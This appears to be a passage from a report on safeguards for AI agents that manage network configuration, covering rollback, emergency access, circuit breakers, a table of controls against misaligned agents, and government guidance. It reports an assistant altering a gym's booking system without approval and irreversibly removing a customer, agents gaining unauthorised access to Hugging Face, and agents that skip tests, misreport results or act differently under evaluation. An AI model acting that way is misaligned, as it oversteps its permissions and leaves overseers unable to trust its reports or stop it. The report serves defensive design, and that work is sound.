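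*Would You Have Noticed?* (2026), a RIPE Labs article, describes a BGP anomaly detector built on public routing data. Its developers tested it on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and in a blind test with one network's operations team. It worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes. An operator therefore cannot copy another's thresholds and would have to adjust a detector to its own traffic, which requires a long record of normal activity. When a company has just introduced agents, its old record may no longer describe normal activity, because the agents make more changes than its engineers did.

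### Rollback and the last good state

Stopping the agent does not repair the network, and some repairs after the February outage took more than four hours. Automatic rollback is meant to avoid such delays. It works best when each machine keeps its own copy of the last good configuration. Microsoft's network gateways recovered this way in September 2026. The company's automatic rollback had failed in July because it depended on the connection that had been lost.

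Tuber and Trumic describe a plan to take snapshots of Cloudflare's addressing database and release them gradually, like other changes. If something went wrong with the database, engineers could return one customer, or all of them, to an earlier snapshot almost instantly. However, customers could not make direct changes while engineers repaired the database. Restoring an earlier snapshot may also bring back a security flaw that a later change had fixed.

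Rollback cannot reverse every change an agent makes. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) described an assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Before an agent deletes anything, the operator should therefore know how to restore it.

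Operators may also need to roll back the agent itself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return to one whose behaviour is known. Replacing the language model behind an agent could alter thousands of later decisions, so the replacement should have its own staged rollout.

### Access that survives the outage

If rollback fails, people have to reach the equipment. Facebook and Rogers lost hours because they had no working out-of-band access. An operator can only find out whether its own out-of-band access works by practising with it.

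Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products, so an outage of those products could lock out its engineers. It had emergency access, but Cloudflare says only a handful of people could use it and they had few tools. The company has since opened backup routes to more staff, which shortens repairs but gives an intruder more accounts to steal.

An AI agent should normally have no credentials for the emergency route. Engineers may need it to shut the agent out, and they could not do so reliably if the agent could use the same route.

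### Safety tools with faults of their own

Each control is also software that someone has to write, configure and update. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the outage. Cloudflare was still developing the staged deployment and better correctness checks that might have contained the error.

Some safety tools have failed to prevent harm, and others have caused it. Facebook's audit tool let a dangerous command through, which left the company no worse off than having no tool, except that engineers may have taken more risks because they trusted it. Cloudflare's kill switch started an outage and Amazon's saved pointer blocked a repair, so both did more harm than Facebook's tool. Tools like these two, which act on the live network, need the most testing.

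An operator can first run a new circuit breaker in a mode that only records when it would have acted, and compare the record with when engineers would have wanted it to act. Once the breaker is live, the operator should trigger it from time to time, because a breaker that has never acted may be broken without anyone knowing.

Designers also have to decide whether to block or allow a change when the check on it crashes. Blocking is usually safer for a routing change, since the network then keeps a configuration that works. Google chose to let requests through when its quota checks fail, because blocking had stopped customers' ordinary requests. A crashed check that blocks every change also blocks repairs, so engineers need a way to bypass it that agents cannot use.

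### Controls that a misaligned agent cannot change

An agent that runs some of the controls above itself, by testing its change, reading the measurements and undoing a bad result, will catch many honest mistakes. But a misaligned agent may have reason to skip the test or misreport the result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI systems have given false information, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

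| Control | May be enough for an erroneous agent | Needed against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A role limited to the task | The agent cannot issue or extend credentials |
| Human approval | A reviewer reads the agent's explanation | The reviewer sees effects that separate software has calculated |
| Rules and network model | The agent runs the checks | Another system runs them, and the agent cannot edit the rules |
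| Staged rollout | The agent reads the measurements and decides | Independent measurements decide, and no faster route is open to the agent |
| Circuit breaker | A limit inside the agent's own tool | A separate limit that only people can raise or reset |
| Rollback | The agent restores the old state | People first cut off the agent, then restore copies it could not alter |
| Records | The agent writes its own log | Other systems write the log, and the agent cannot change it |

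The controls in the middle column cost less and work in everyday use, so operators may be tempted to stop there. Operators would see the difference only when an agent acted against them, and by then it would be too late to move the controls. Most of the controls in the right-hand column also improve protection against mistakes, such as when a faulty agent might delete its own log while freeing disk space.

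Operators could have a second agent check the first agent's changes, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. This adds some protection, but two agents running on the same model may share blind spots or an unintended goal. When the stakes are high, the Directorate also asks for a person's approval. A fixed limit, such as 100 withdrawals, has the advantage that an agent can't change it by arguing.

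Even the controls in the right-hand column leave two gaps. First, they will pass a harmful change that breaks no rule and stays within every limit. Second, the software that enforces an agent's permissions may have flaws. OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An operator therefore needs at least one way to disconnect an agent without relying on the systems it works in, for example by switching off the machines that run it.

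### Official guidance and what is binding

Governments have so far mostly offered advice. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cyber security and infrastructure agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works.

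The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as the first cyber security guidance from these five countries specifically on agents. The guidance applies to government, industry and critical infrastructure. Its most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to critical systems.

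Read literally, this would rule out letting an agent change BGP routes or DNS records at a large operator. But the same document describes controls for high-impact actions, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, presumably because the agencies expect some organisations to give agents such tasks anyway. The agencies also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping tasks of little value. For work like Cloudflare's cleanup, an ordinary script with a fixed limit may be safer than an agent.

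On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed possible safeguards, including live monitoring, alerts, records of actions and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. Its cyber security centre issued another reminder in August after the incident at the gym.

None of this guidance is binding. The NSA, one of the agencies behind the May document, says organisations are "encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures. However, a regulator could make parts of it compulsory through a rule, or a customer could do so through a contract. Crowell & Moring expects such demands to increase and advises organisations to keep records of how they have reduced the risks.
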